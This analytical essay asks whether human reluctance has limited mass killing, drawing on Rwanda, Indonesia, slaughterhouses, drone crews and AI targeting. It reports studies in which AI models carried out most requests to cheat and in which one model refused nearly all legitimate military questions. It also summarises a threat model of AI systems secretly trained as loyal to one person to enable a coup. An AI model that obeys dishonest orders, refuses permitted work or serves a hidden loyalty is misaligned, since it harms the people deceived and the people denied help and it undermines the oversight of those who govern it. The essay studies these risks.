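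The historian Geoffrey Robinson argues in *The Killing Season* (2018) that the timing of the 1965–66 mass killings in Indonesia depended on the army. Mass killing began early in Aceh, where the regional commanders wanted it and had enough troops. In Bali it began in earnest only in December, around the time that army commandos landed. West Java, where commanders preferred to arrest people, had relatively few deaths. The commandos' leader reportedly said that he had to egg people on in Java but restrain them in Bali. He had an obvious interest in blaming the Balinese, which weakens his remark as evidence of their eagerness.

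When the killing in Indonesia stopped, the army was still holding hundreds of thousands of prisoners it could have killed. It had wanted to destroy the Communist Party and had largely done so by the spring of 1966. No evidence suggests that it spared the prisoners because its killers were worn out, although reluctance or fatigue might have limited the toll in a case like this.

### Was Rwanda short of killers?

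In some Rwandan communities, the killers ran out of victims before reluctance or fatigue stopped them. Almost all of the 41 Tutsi killed in the Shyanda community that McDoom studied died in a single day. The attacks there ended because nobody was left to find, and men went to raid other areas. In one northern community, attackers killed 46 people in two days. The hunt in Maraba continued from April until the rebels arrived in July, although most of the victims died in the first weeks. The killing in these communities does not appear to have slowed because people were sick of it.

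In theory, other perpetrators could also have done the killing that ordinary participants did directly. In Straus's illustration, if all 180,000 ordinary civilians had refused, the remaining 20,000 perpetrators could have killed the same 500,000 people by killing 25 each instead of 19, or one victim every four days over 100 days. Small units elsewhere had killed many times faster than that.

But the civilians also did things that the militiamen could not easily have done without them. They knew who was Tutsi and where people were likely to hide, and they guarded the roads and searched the marshes. If most of them had refused, far more Tutsi might have survived until the rebels came, mainly because the killers would have had trouble finding them.

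The evidence on recruitment suggests that organisers could overcome much of the unwillingness to take part. Militiamen travelled by vehicle and rain made dirt tracks difficult to use, so villages far from a main road received fewer militiamen if it rained heavily along the way. By comparing such villages with others, Rogall (2015), in *Mobilizing the Masses for Genocide*, estimated that each additional militiaman brought in 7.3 more civilian perpetrators and led to about 13 more deaths. The militiamen seem to have led by example in most villages, but apparently had to use force in the 9 percent or so with many mixed marriages.

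Rogall attributes at least 83 percent of the killings to armed groups that made up about a tenth of the perpetrators. This is close to Straus's 75 percent, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Rogall's includes killings by civilians whom the militiamen had recruited. The estimate also assumes that rain on the tracks the militiamen used affected the killing only by delaying them. If the rain also kept local attackers indoors or helped people escape, the militia's influence was smaller than estimated.

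Propaganda led others to take part. Yanagizawa-Drott compared villages that could receive the extremist radio station RTLM with villages where hills blocked the signal, and attributed about 51,000 prosecutions, a tenth of the total, to the station's broadcasts. If a radio station could add that many perpetrators in three months, many people who had not yet joined were not firmly opposed to joining.

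Reluctance mattered more among officials. In the south, the prefect of Butare, a Tutsi, opposed the genocide, and mass killing in Maraba and Shyanda began about two weeks later than in the north. The government then dismissed him, and the local mayors gave way. The delay could have saved people who used it to leave the country, but thousands of Tutsi had gathered at a parish in Maraba, where attackers massacred them. When the lowest-ranking official in Shyanda asked a group why they were going to kill and loot, their leader told the official he no longer held his post.

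McDoom thinks a mayor who kept refusing would have lost his job or his life. Giti, in the north, was the only commune under government control where Straus found no genocide. Its mayor had opposed the violence from the start, and the rebels arrived in April, before anyone had replaced him.

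## Slaughterhouse work as a comparison

The Rwandan who called killing a full-time job did it for three months at most. Slaughterhouse workers kill animals for years, for wages, so they are one of the few groups in which researchers can study killing repeated over a very long period. *The Psychological Impact of Slaughterhouse Employment* (Slade and Alleyne, 2021) puts the number of animals killed worldwide at more than 70 billion a year. More recent UN statistics put it above 80 billion, most of them chickens.

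Many people reject the comparison. In 2003 the animal rights group PETA launched an exhibition that paired photographs of Holocaust victims with photographs of farm animals, and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, condemned it. Perpetrators have often called their victims animals, as when Rwandan killers called Tutsi cockroaches, so the comparison can seem to repeat the insult. It can also insult slaughterhouse workers, whose work is lawful. These are good objections to claiming that the two kinds of killing are morally alike, but they have less force if the question is only how workers and employers cope with killing every working day.

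Slaughterhouse work differs greatly from mass murder. Slaughter is legal and most people eat meat, so a slaughterer doesn't risk prosecution, and he can resign if he hates the work. Most people also care much less about cattle than about human beings. Cattle can panic, but they can't beg for their lives or plan a revolt, as prisoners did at Treblinka and Sobibor. These differences should make slaughter easier to bear than murder, so a worker who copes well with killing cattle might not cope with killing people. On the other hand, a slaughterer has no grievance against a cow, whereas many perpetrators hated or feared their victims.

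### Pachirat's months on the kill floor

The political scientist Timothy Pachirat worked at a cattle slaughterhouse in Nebraska for more than five months without telling the managers that he was a researcher. In an interview, Solomon's *Working Undercover in a Slaughterhouse* (2012), he said that the plant employed about 800 people and killed about one animal every twelve seconds, or between 2,200 and 2,500 on a typical day.

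Pachirat counted 121 jobs on the kill floor. A worker called the knocker shot each animal in the head with a captive bolt gun, which drives a steel bolt into the skull. An overhead line then carried the animal around several corners and out of the knocker's sight, to two workers who cut its arteries and veins. According to Azad's 2015 review of Pachirat's book, *Every Twelve Seconds*, only seven people had contact with live cattle. Four of them did the killing, including one who spaced the stunned animals along the line. Fewer than 20 people in the plant could see the killing, and only the knocker both saw the animals conscious and struck the first blow.

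The other workers saw the knocker as the one who did the killing, which let them think of their own jobs as something other than killing. Pachirat sums up their attitude as "only the knocker". The Nation's *The Flesh Underneath* recounts that nobody could believe Pachirat when he said he wanted to learn the job. A co-worker named Tyler warned him that it would mess him up, and said that knockers had to see a psychologist or psychiatrist every three months. Tyler may have been repeating a rumour. Pachirat never managed to interview the knocker, so his fieldwork is good evidence of how the others explained their part in the killing, but little evidence of how the job affected the knocker himself.

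The Brazilian policemen who captured suspects and left the torture to colleagues had a similar excuse. The slaughterhouse, however, had an obvious practical reason to divide the work, which was hygiene. Cattle arrive covered in faeces, so the plant separates workers who handle animals with their hides on from those who handle skinned carcasses. Pachirat doubts that anyone designed the plant to hide the killing from the workers, so its layout is not evidence that the managers worried about the workers' feelings.

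Pachirat first spent several weeks hanging livers in a room just above freezing, where he mainly struggled with boredom. The managers then sent him to the chutes to drive live cattle towards the knocker. He did the job badly, and after four days they sent him back to the livers, to his relief. His departure from the chutes evidently did not change the number of cattle killed.

During one afternoon break, workers saw police shoot a cow that had escaped from another slaughterhouse. They were still angry and disgusted at lunch the next day, and many identified with the animal. After lunch they went back to work on a floor that killed 2,500 cattle a day. They seem to have felt real sympathy, but for an animal that was not part of their routine work.

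### Getting used to the work

The sociologist Marcel Sebastian interviewed 13 German slaughterers about how they manage their emotions. TU Dortmund's *New Study on Emotion Work in the Slaughterhouse* describes the result, when they succeed, as professional emotional neutrality. The men avoided forming relationships with individual animals and concentrated on less unpleasant parts of the job. They also described the animals as resources and considered the killing legitimate because it followed animal welfare rules.

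Faunalytics' *How Slaughterhouse Workers Learn To Emotionally Detach* reports that nearly all the men said killing left them unaffected, but several who had insisted on this described upsetting episodes once they trusted the interviewer. Some had felt pity when calves tried to suckle, and during the mass culls of the "mad cow disease" crisis, which seemed pointless to them. They suppressed the feeling and went back to work.

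Supervisors chose the men for the interviews and probably picked those who coped best. Nearly all of them grew up in families that produced meat and had seen or helped with slaughter when they were young. Their calm may come more from their upbringing than from repeating the work.

South African slaughterers found the work harder at first. The 13 men interviewed for *Slaughtering for a living* described fear, guilt and sadness in their first weeks or months, and some had nightmares about their first kill. One man said the shame began on the first day but then passed. Another said that killing cattle every day had made him so irritable at home that he could kick a dog or cat. Getting used to the killing evidently doesn't prevent other kinds of strain.

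Workers who kill animals in an emergency seem to fare worse. *Traumatic Stress of Frontline Workers in Culling Livestock Animals in South Korea* (Park, Chun and Joo, 2020) surveyed people who had culled livestock to control disease, and classed three-quarters of them as at high risk of mental health problems. These workers were often killing animals that nobody would eat, which supports the idea that people find killing harder when it seems a waste. But they also worked in very hard conditions, and an online survey may attract people with complaints. South Korea has still culled millions of animals in several outbreaks.

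### Slaughter workers' mental health

Slade and Alleyne found only 14 studies of the psychological effects of slaughterhouse work that met their criteria, half of them from the United States. In the studies of mental health, the workers generally did worse than comparison groups, especially on depression and anxiety, but it is much less clear that killing was the cause.

One study found depressive symptoms in 48 percent of women at a US poultry plant, compared with 20 percent of working women. After the researchers adjusted for social and economic differences, the rate among the poultry workers was still 80 percent higher. But the women did many different jobs, and large poultry plants kill most birds by machine, so most of the women probably never killed one. In a Brazilian study of 951 workers, depression and anxiety were most common in the cutting section. Slade and Alleyne treat this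 as evidence that people closer to the slaughter suffer more, but cutters usually work on animals that are already dead.

A Danish study is better evidence that slaughter itself matters. It compared 58 slaughterhouse workers with people in 44 other occupations and found that the slaughterhouse workers had lower wellbeing. Janitors and home care workers, whose jobs experts had rated as similarly dirty and low in prestige, did no worse than people in other occupations. The effect was small, however, and slaughterhouse workers, unlike janitors, spend the day using knives near fast machinery, which could explain some of the difference.

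*Prevalence of serious psychological distress among slaughterhouse workers* (2017) surveyed 137 workers at another US plant and found serious distress in 4.4 percent of them, compared with 3.6 percent of the general population. That is six workers, where the national rate would predict five. The study did not identify any feature of the work that raised the risk, though it is sometimes cited as further evidence of harm.

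Poverty, injury and migration could each explain much of the distress. Slade and Alleyne report that amputations happen about twice a week in US slaughterhouses, and that migrants make up 70 percent of slaughterhouse workers in Britain. Plants also tend to be in poor areas where mental illness is already common, and they hire people other employers turn away, including some with criminal records. Migration may not increase distress, though. At the US plant with 137 workers, serious distress was about six times as common among non-Hispanic white workers as among Hispanic ones, but this comparison depends on only six distressed people and could easily be due to chance.

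Following the same people over time would help separate these causes. Researchers followed women at the US poultry plant for five years. At the first interview, 46 percent were depressed. The rate then fell, but so did the number of women still taking part. The women may have adjusted to the work, or the most depressed may have dropped out.

Torella (2025), in *This overlooked cause of PTSD is only going to get worse*, describes only a handful of small studies of perpetration-induced traumatic stress in slaughterhouses, and the share of workers with PTSD is still unknown. Employers are often unwilling to let researchers in, and may not be looking for the problem themselves. *Hazards of the job* (2024) examined the occupational health programmes of 26 Brazilian slaughterhouses and found that none listed mental disorders as a possible result of working conditions. The programmes mentioned depression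 and anxiety only as conditions that made someone unfit for certain tasks.

### Do slaughterhouses increase crime?

Some writers suspect that killing animals all day makes workers more violent at home and in public. If so, repetition would weaken their restraint rather than their ability to keep killing.

In *Slaughterhouses and Increased Crime Rates*, Fitzgerald, Kalof and Dietz (2009) tested this idea with data on 581 rural US counties from 1994 to 2002. They examined whether arrests and reported crimes rose with slaughterhouse employment within the same county, so fixed differences between counties could not explain the results. They also adjusted for unemployment, poverty, migration and the number of young men. They compared slaughterhouses with five other industries, including truck trailer manufacturing and industrial laundries, most of which also had low pay, repetitive work and many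 injuries.

An average slaughterhouse, with 175 workers, was associated with a 3 percent rise in an index of arrests and a 4 percent rise in an index of reported crimes. None of the other industries had a significant effect on either index. The slaughterhouse effects are modest, but under the model, arrests would more than double in a county with 7,500 slaughterhouse workers.

The results for particular crimes are less consistent. The table converts the study's estimates per worker into the change expected from an average slaughterhouse.

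| Outcome | 1994–1997 | 1994–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 8% more | 11% fewer |
| Arrests for violent crime | 4% more | 10% fewer |
| Arrests for rape | No significant change | 6% more |
| Reports of rape | No significant change | 11% fewer |

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that the results for arrests changed because official statistics began to include small custom slaughterers in 1998. That addition seems too small to explain such a large reversal, since it brought in 514 businesses with one to four employees each, or about 2,000 workers at most, in an industry of roughly 142,000. Over the whole period, industrial laundries were also associated with more arrests overall.

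A second US study, of 248 rural counties, found that slaughterhouses were associated with 22 percent more arrests overall and 166 percent more arrests for rape, but it found no significant effect on violent crime. Neither study could identify who committed the crimes. A new plant also brings in strangers and cash, and perhaps more police, which could also raise arrests.

*Slaughterhouse Closures and Reduced Crime Rates* (2025) has a stronger design because it uses a change that had nothing to do with crime. A 2007 sanitary reform in Colombia led more than 400 slaughterhouses to close at different times. Assaults and thefts fell in municipalities where all the slaughterhouses closed. The theory that slaughter makes people violent fits the fall in assaults better than the fall in thefts, since there is no obvious reason why killing cattle would make someone steal. Closing a slaughterhouse also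 ends the trade around it, which may itself affect crime.

### Has distress ever reduced output?

None of these studies describes a plant that killed fewer animals because its workers were too distressed. In a Danish survey of 4,407 slaughterhouse workers, half had symptoms of stress, but they took time off mainly because of physical injuries.

Plants can keep running even when they lose many workers. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office reported that staff turnover at some meat and poultry plants exceeded 100 percent a year. At that rate, a plant the size of Pachirat's would have to hire about 15 people a week, but very few of them would do the killing. If each of the four people who killed the cattle lasted only a month, the plant would need 48 of them a year to kill more than half a million animals. In the simple model of killing capacity, how long each man lasts hardly matters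 if a replacement is always available.

A slaughterer interviewed for Modern Farmer's *Inside a Slaughterhouse* (2024) said small operations struggle to find and keep workers. Nobody has measured how much of this turnover is due to distress about killing. The job also involves heavy lifting, slippery floors and freezing temperatures, any of which could drive people away.

Employers fill most of these jobs without paying much, because they recruit people with few alternatives. Most of Pachirat's co-workers were immigrants from Latin America, Southeast Asia and East Africa. *A rural community bets on a beef slaughterhouse* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a new plant in North Platte, Nebraska, whose owners hope instead to attract local people who would never have considered such work. If the owners succeed, that will suggest that some people avoid slaughterhouse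 work because of the conditions rather than the killing.

A shortage of workers can reduce a slaughterhouse's output. In the spring of 2020, when Covid-19 infections left American meat plants short of workers, the number of cattle and pigs slaughtered fell for a time by roughly 40 percent. In 2021 British farmers had to kill thousands of healthy pigs on their farms because abattoirs had too few butchers to cut up the carcasses, due in large part to the pandemic and the loss of migrant workers after Brexit. Distress about killing doesn't appear to have been an important cause of either shortage.

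Machines now do much of the killing in slaughterhouses. US rules have generally limited chicken plants to 140 birds a minute on each line, though waivers let some run at 175. At 140, a bird passes every 0.43 seconds, too fast for one person to kill them all with a knife. In a typical large plant, an electrified water bath stuns the birds, a rotating blade cuts their necks, and a worker kills any that the blade misses. Other plants stun the birds with gas before anyone hangs them on the line. Many large pig plants lower the animals into carbon dioxide in groups. Cattle are bigger and vary more in size, and in most plants a person still stuns them one at a time.

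Speed and labour costs are enough to explain why companies bought these machines, so automation is weak evidence that workers' distress was a problem for the companies. Automation may not have relieved much distress either. Many of the remaining workers cut up carcasses, and the Brazilian study found the most depression and anxiety among people doing that job.

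## Killing at a distance and with machine assistance

Slaughterhouse machines put distance between workers and the animals they kill, and aircraft have long done the same for people who kill in war. If reluctance depends on contact with the victim, as Milgram's experiments suggest, bomber crews should have felt little of it. Drone crews, who may be thousands of miles away, should feel even less.

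### Bomber crews over Germany

Lee's *The Distance Paradox* describes how aircrew moved further and further from the people they killed. In January 1918 the British pilot James McCudden shot down a German aircraft from about 100 yards and saw pieces of wood fall off it. By the Second World War bombers flew as high as 25,000 feet, where the crew could see a burning city but not the people in it.

On the night of 27 July 1943, more than 700 British bombers set off a firestorm in Hamburg. That week's raids killed roughly 37,000 people, most of them in the firestorm. The Germans shot about as many people at Babyn Yar in two days. Grossman puts bomber crews at the far end of his scale of distance, where he sees virtually no resistance to killing.

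Many airmen still broke down. IBCC Digital Archive's *A round up of the Digital Archive in 2024* estimates that 5,000 to 6,000 of the 125,000 men who flew with the RAF's Bomber Command, or 4 to 5 percent, became emotional or psychiatric casualties. More than 55,000 died, about ten times as many. According to Evening Star's *War Neurosis* (1946), a wing commander told doctors after the war that few men finished their tour of duty fit, and that the main causes of neurosis in the air force were fear and fatigue. Wartime surveys of RAF aircrew found about a third of the cases in Bomber Command and another third in flying training, where the men were not bombing anyone.

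The bomber crews' fatigue was therefore real, but it probably came more from the danger of flying than from an aversion to killing. Drone crews are a better test because they kill without being in danger.

### How many drone operators have PTSD

The psychologist Wayne Chappelle led several surveys of US Air Force drone crews, including those reported in Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators*, and Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*. The table also includes an earlier survey and a study of medical records, both discussed in *Drone Personnel* (2017), and an army figure cited in Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*.

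| Group | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 709 Air Force drone pilots, 2003–2011 | PTSD diagnosis and treatment in medical records | Under 1% |
| 670 Air Force drone operators, 2012 survey | High-risk score on a questionnaire | 5% |
| 1,084 Air Force drone operators, 2014 survey | Symptoms that fit the criteria for PTSD | 4.3% |
| 715 Air Force drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event, 2019 survey | Symptoms that fit newer criteria | 6.15% |
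| US Army drone operators | New cases of PTSD within 24 months | 8.2% |

These rates are lower than the 10 to 18 percent that Chappelle and colleagues cite for troops returning from deployment. Xue and colleagues' own figures do not support their claim that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops.

The comparison between drone crews and the crews of manned aircraft is less clear. The medical records showed no significant difference, but in the 2012 survey only 1 percent of manned-aircraft pilots were at high risk, compared with 5 percent of drone operators. Aircrew have a reason to hide symptoms from doctors who can ground them, so the anonymous surveys may be more accurate. But only about half of those invited to take the 2014 survey did so.

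Overwork explains some of the distress. In the 2014 survey, people who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent over two years in the job were more likely to have PTSD symptoms. But killing mattered too, especially when bystanders or civilians died. In the 2019 survey, PTSD was more common among people who had more often seen bystanders killed, and among those who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. In interviews with 74 crew members, those who had seen civilian casualties were nearly twice as likely to report a negative reaction to a strike.

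Less is known about moral injury. Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 380 people for *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* and found that moral injury was most strongly linked to events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible. They did not estimate how many people had moral injury, and suggested that those who had been through the worst events may have been more likely to leave. Congress has now told the Pentagon to find out how common moral injury is, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026).

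### Why video brings the victim closer

Blair and House (2017) argue in *Avengers in Wrath* that physical distance matters less than how clearly a crew can see a person and how long they watch. Blair flew gunships over Iraq and then Predator drones, and House counselled drone crews. Before a strike on a particular man, a crew may watch him for days or weeks as he shops, prays and spends time with his wife and children. The sensor operator, who keeps the camera and the guiding laser on him, also has to guess where he will run when he hears the missile, which means imagining what he is thinking. The crews who bombed Hamburg could not see people clearly enough or watch them long enough to do this.

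Lee, who drew on 90 interviews with members of the RAF's drone force, thinks that a drone's camera at full zoom gives a view much like McCudden's from 100 yards. But McCudden was much further away by the time the aircraft he had shot hit the ground, whereas a drone crew stays to inspect the bodies. Crews also watch other people's violence, which includes some of the worst things they see. One sensor operator described coming back from a school trip with children and, 18 hours later, watching someone behead a prisoner. Drone crews' trauma therefore comes partly from what they witness others do, so their PTSD rates don't measure aversion to killing alone.

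Blair and House describe a pilot, a parent, who waited hours for a targeted man to walk far enough away from his child. After the strike, the child came back and tried to put the pieces of the man's body together. The pilot asked for another crew to take over, but the man was already dead.

Closeness did not always make killing harder. Blair and House reported that when a target had tortured hostages or murdered aid workers, the crews who knew most about him found the strike less traumatic. Commanders therefore told crews as much as they could about their targets. The report of less trauma is an impression from working with crews rather than a measurement, but it fits the way perpetrators elsewhere relied on accusations against their victims. A leader could counter the effect of the video by telling the crew about a target's crimes, real or invented, although this would be harder if the target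 were a small child.

### Whether drone crews refused or wore out

For *Distance in War* (2015), Campo interviewed more than 100 American drone crew members who had killed people. Nearly three-quarters had felt some emotion after their first strike, and about a third reported negative emotions. Only 4 percent were so averse to killing that they took steps to avoid it. Half of this group told their superiors, who moved them away from likely strikes, and the other half secretly avoided killing. Campo, an air force officer, mentions no strike that their absence prevented.

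Hesitation over particular targets seems to have achieved more. Twenty-two people described an order to strike that did not feel right to them. They delayed, checked and recommended or demanded something else, and all of them believed they had prevented civilian deaths. Nobody can verify these stories, and people like to remember themselves as careful. But the stories are plausible, because the air force also wanted to avoid killing civilians and so had reason to listen. At Józefów, a policeman who pointed out that the victims were civilians would have given Major Trapp no new reason to stop, because Trapp already knew.

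Drone crews are also a rare case in which fatigue reduced operations that leaders wanted. In 2015 The New York Times reported that the US Air Force was cutting its daily drone patrols from 65 to 60 because operators were burning out and leaving, even though commanders were asking for more flights. However, most of this work was surveillance, and Campo attributes the exhaustion found in an earlier survey mainly to shift work and long hours. The air force responded by paying bonuses to pilots who stayed and hiring contractors to fly some surveillance missions.

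### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

A drone crew that watches a man for a week learns a lot about him, but software that recommends targets can cut the time spent on each person to seconds. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six unnamed intelligence officers' accounts of one such system, called Lavender. They said it rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad and, early in the war, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

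One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, before approving a bombing. At that pace, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 targets in 26 eight-hour days. The officers also said the army knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal requirements. The officers' accounts and the army's reply could both be partly true, since requiring an independent check doesn't establish how long analysts spent on it.

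If the officers are right, the system made errors and reviewers were in too much of a hurry to catch them. Neither problem means that anyone was more willing to kill. Lowered reluctance would mean that officers approved strikes they would have refused if they had chosen the targets themselves.

There is also a little evidence that machine assistance makes killing easier. One Israeli officer told The Guardian, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But the officer also said everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, so grief and anger had probably already weakened their reluctance. Officers also said the army allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill 15 or 20 civilians. If so, the software doesn't explain that limit, because people set it.

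Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, argues that commanders may use AI as "moral insulation", so that a killing feels technically authorised instead of like their own decision. In *Computer says, “war”*, which is mainly about decisions to start wars, Erskine and Miller (2026) point to automation bias, the tendency to trust and follow a computer's recommendations. An officer with automation bias believes the machine when it identifies a target as a militant, while one who uses it as moral insulation may doubt the identification and approve the strike anyway.

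### The strike on a school in Minab

American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir, in the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped them hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

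Press reports citing US officials say outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

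Outdated intelligence causes errors, and people in a hurry may ignore warnings. Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government blamed partly on outdated maps.

None of these explanations implies that someone knew the building was full of children and attacked it anyway. Reluctance can't protect people the attackers don't know are there. A crew that had watched the school for a day would probably have seen the children, and some crew members might have objected, as Campo's 22 did. Fast targeting may therefore make reluctance less useful without changing how anyone feels about killing.

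### Asking people and machines to cheat

Experiments can separate lowered reluctance from error and haste more easily than accounts of a war can. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied cheating for small sums of money. Participants watched a die roll in private and were paid according to the number they reported. When they reported it themselves, 95 percent were honest.

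Other participants had a machine report their die rolls for them. About 75 percent of those who had to tell it exactly which number to report for each roll stayed honest, compared with about 15 percent of those who only set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". People were apparently much more willing to cheat if they did not have to ask for it explicitly. But when they wrote instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more than they asked people to in the die game, and only slightly more in a second game about taxes. The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than whether it went to a machine or a person.

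The researchers then gave the written instructions to people and to AI models. The table uses figures from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* to show how often each carried out a request to cheat as much as possible.

| Game | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

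Most of the people refused, even though they could earn a bonus by complying. This is good evidence that human reluctance can block a dishonest order, at least when the person giving it has only one helper. If each new person had the same 42 percent chance of complying, someone who could ask up to five people would find one willing to cheat 93 percent of the time, the same as with GPT-4.

Three other models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, also complied with most requests for full cheating. Safeguards reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it. An explicit ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was the easiest to restrain.

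Cheating for a few cents is very different from killing. The share of people who refuse also evidently depends on more than how bad the act is, since people were more obedient in Milgram's first experiment than in the die game, even though the shocks seemed dangerous.

### Whether newer models refuse harmful orders

The models in those experiments are now old, and a model's willingness to cheat at dice is a poor guide to its other behaviour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 percent of the requests for full cheating in the die game, but refused about 85 percent of the tasks in AgentHarm, a 2024 test of 110 harmful tasks such as fraud and harassment. Mistral Large 2 refused only about 1 percent of the AgentHarm tasks, so refusal rates varied widely between developers' models.

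More recent models do better on plainly harmful requests. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to more than 99 percent of them in single exchanges. Models can also refuse too much. In 2026 Jack FitzGerald and colleagues tested public models on legitimate military questions written by US Army veterans. The most cautious model refused about 98 percent of the questions, so its refusals don't show that it can recognise an unlawful order.

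No public test appears to have put a current model in a position like that of the policemen at Józefów, where an authority it normally obeys tells it to help kill civilians. High refusal rates on other tests are encouraging, but they don't show what a model would do if the order looked like routine work, such as ranking a list of names.

### Weapons that attack without approval

Some weapons already kill without anyone approving the target. A landmine kills whoever steps on it, and the soldier who buried it may be miles away. Since the 1980s, warships have carried automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx, that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them without an operator's approval. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the same era, searches for enemy radars and dives into them.

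In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can steer themselves over the last part of their flight, because jamming often cuts the radio link. A person usually picks the target first. Cases in which a weapon found and attacked people by itself are much harder to confirm. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones may have done so in Libya in 2020, but it did not establish that they had killed anyone. As of late 2026, no government appears to have acknowledged using such weapons against people on a large scale.

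US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not necessarily require a person to approve each target. According to Filler, the United States and several allies increasingly argue that commanders can exercise control by choosing the kinds of target and setting limits beforehand. A commander who does this decides before seeing any particular victim, as the German officials who set the rations for Soviet prisoners did.

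## What would follow if killing no longer needed human hands

In most large massacres, leaders had enough men who would kill, or could find more. The claim that reluctance kept the toll down is therefore a weak basis for predicting the effect of machines. But rulers have also needed people simply because nobody can massacre a city or hold down a country alone. An argument based on this dependence holds even if most soldiers feel little aversion to killing.

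### Rulers who need no soldiers

Forethought argues that AI could remove a check on coups. Coups are rare in mature democracies, it says, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same, so a general who wants to seize power has to win many of them over. He would not need to persuade them if machines loyal to him alone could do their work. Forethought assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, able to outdo top human experts at designing weapons and planning strategy, and to control robots that fully replace soldiers.

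One person or a small group could gain control of automated forces in several ways. A head of state could openly insist that military systems obey him, on the grounds that he commands the armed forces. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and those systems could build the same loyalty into their successors. A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over other people's weapons. None of these plotters would need to automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when no other forces stepped in.

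After taking power, a ruler could use machines to replace even the people who had helped him. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if machines did the strikers' jobs. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders "a crucial check on power". That check seems to have helped protesters in Leipzig in 1989, but it failed in Beijing the same year. A ruler who already has loyal units, as Assad had in Syria, would gain less from robots than one who doesn't.

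A dictator with a robot army would be able to kill on a huge scale, but would still need a motive.

### Compassion, and cruelty that does not tire

Campaigners against autonomous weapons are more interested in what soldiers feel. In *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Acheson (2025) argues that algorithms would make a perfect killing machine because they lack the empathy or conscience that might hold a soldier back, and would never hesitate or challenge a commander. Acheson also warns that systems able to learn from experience may do things nobody programmed them to do. The same weapon could hardly be both perfectly obedient and unpredictable, though different weapons might have either fault.

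Compassion did little for the people shot at Józefów, though many of the killers were distressed. It saved lives when the person who felt it could act on it, as Hugh Thompson did with his helicopter at My Lai and a few camp commandants did by letting villagers feed Soviet prisoners. If machines replaced only riflemen, little of this protection might be lost, but much more could be lost if they also replaced pilots and commandants.

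Some writers worry more about extreme suffering than about the number of deaths. In *Avoiding the Worst* (2022), Tobias Baumann discusses the risk of suffering on a far greater scale than any in history. Some of it might be a side effect, as in factory farming, and some might be deliberate, because people can be sadistic or want to punish. In a 2020 essay, David Althaus and Baumann argued that malevolent people in power are especially dangerous, partly because advanced technology could help them stay in power indefinitely.

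Human torturers get tired, and their victims eventually die. Nobody knows whether computer programs could suffer, but if they could, a machine could torment one for as long as it had electricity. Somebody would still have to want that suffering or be indifferent to it, which is why Althaus and Baumann concentrate on who gains power.

### Three invented cases

In the simple model of killing capacity, replacing men with machines raises the willing share to 100 percent and means that nobody wears out.

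The first example is a mass killing for which the leaders already have enough willing men. In the starting case, 500 men, 80 percent of them willing, each kill ten people a day, and 90,000 people are within reach. The table shows what happens if machines are added and if 1,000 people can escape each day.

| Killers | Killed per day | Deaths if nobody escapes | Deaths if 1,000 escape each day |
|---|---|---|---|
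| 500 men, 80% willing | 4,000 | 90,000 | 72,000 |
| 500 machines, as fast as the men | 5,000 | 90,000 | 75,000 |
| 500 machines, ten times as fast | 50,000 | 90,000 | 88,000 |

If the victims are trapped, the machines don't change the death toll. If some can escape, removing reluctance adds 3,000 deaths, and the extra speed adds another 13,000. Better searching could add even more. Suppose software that tracked phones and faces found 30,000 people who would otherwise have stayed hidden. The men in the starting case have capacity to spare, so they could kill them all without armed robots. In Rwanda the organisers relied on neighbours to find people, and this may be the most dangerous kind of human help to automate.

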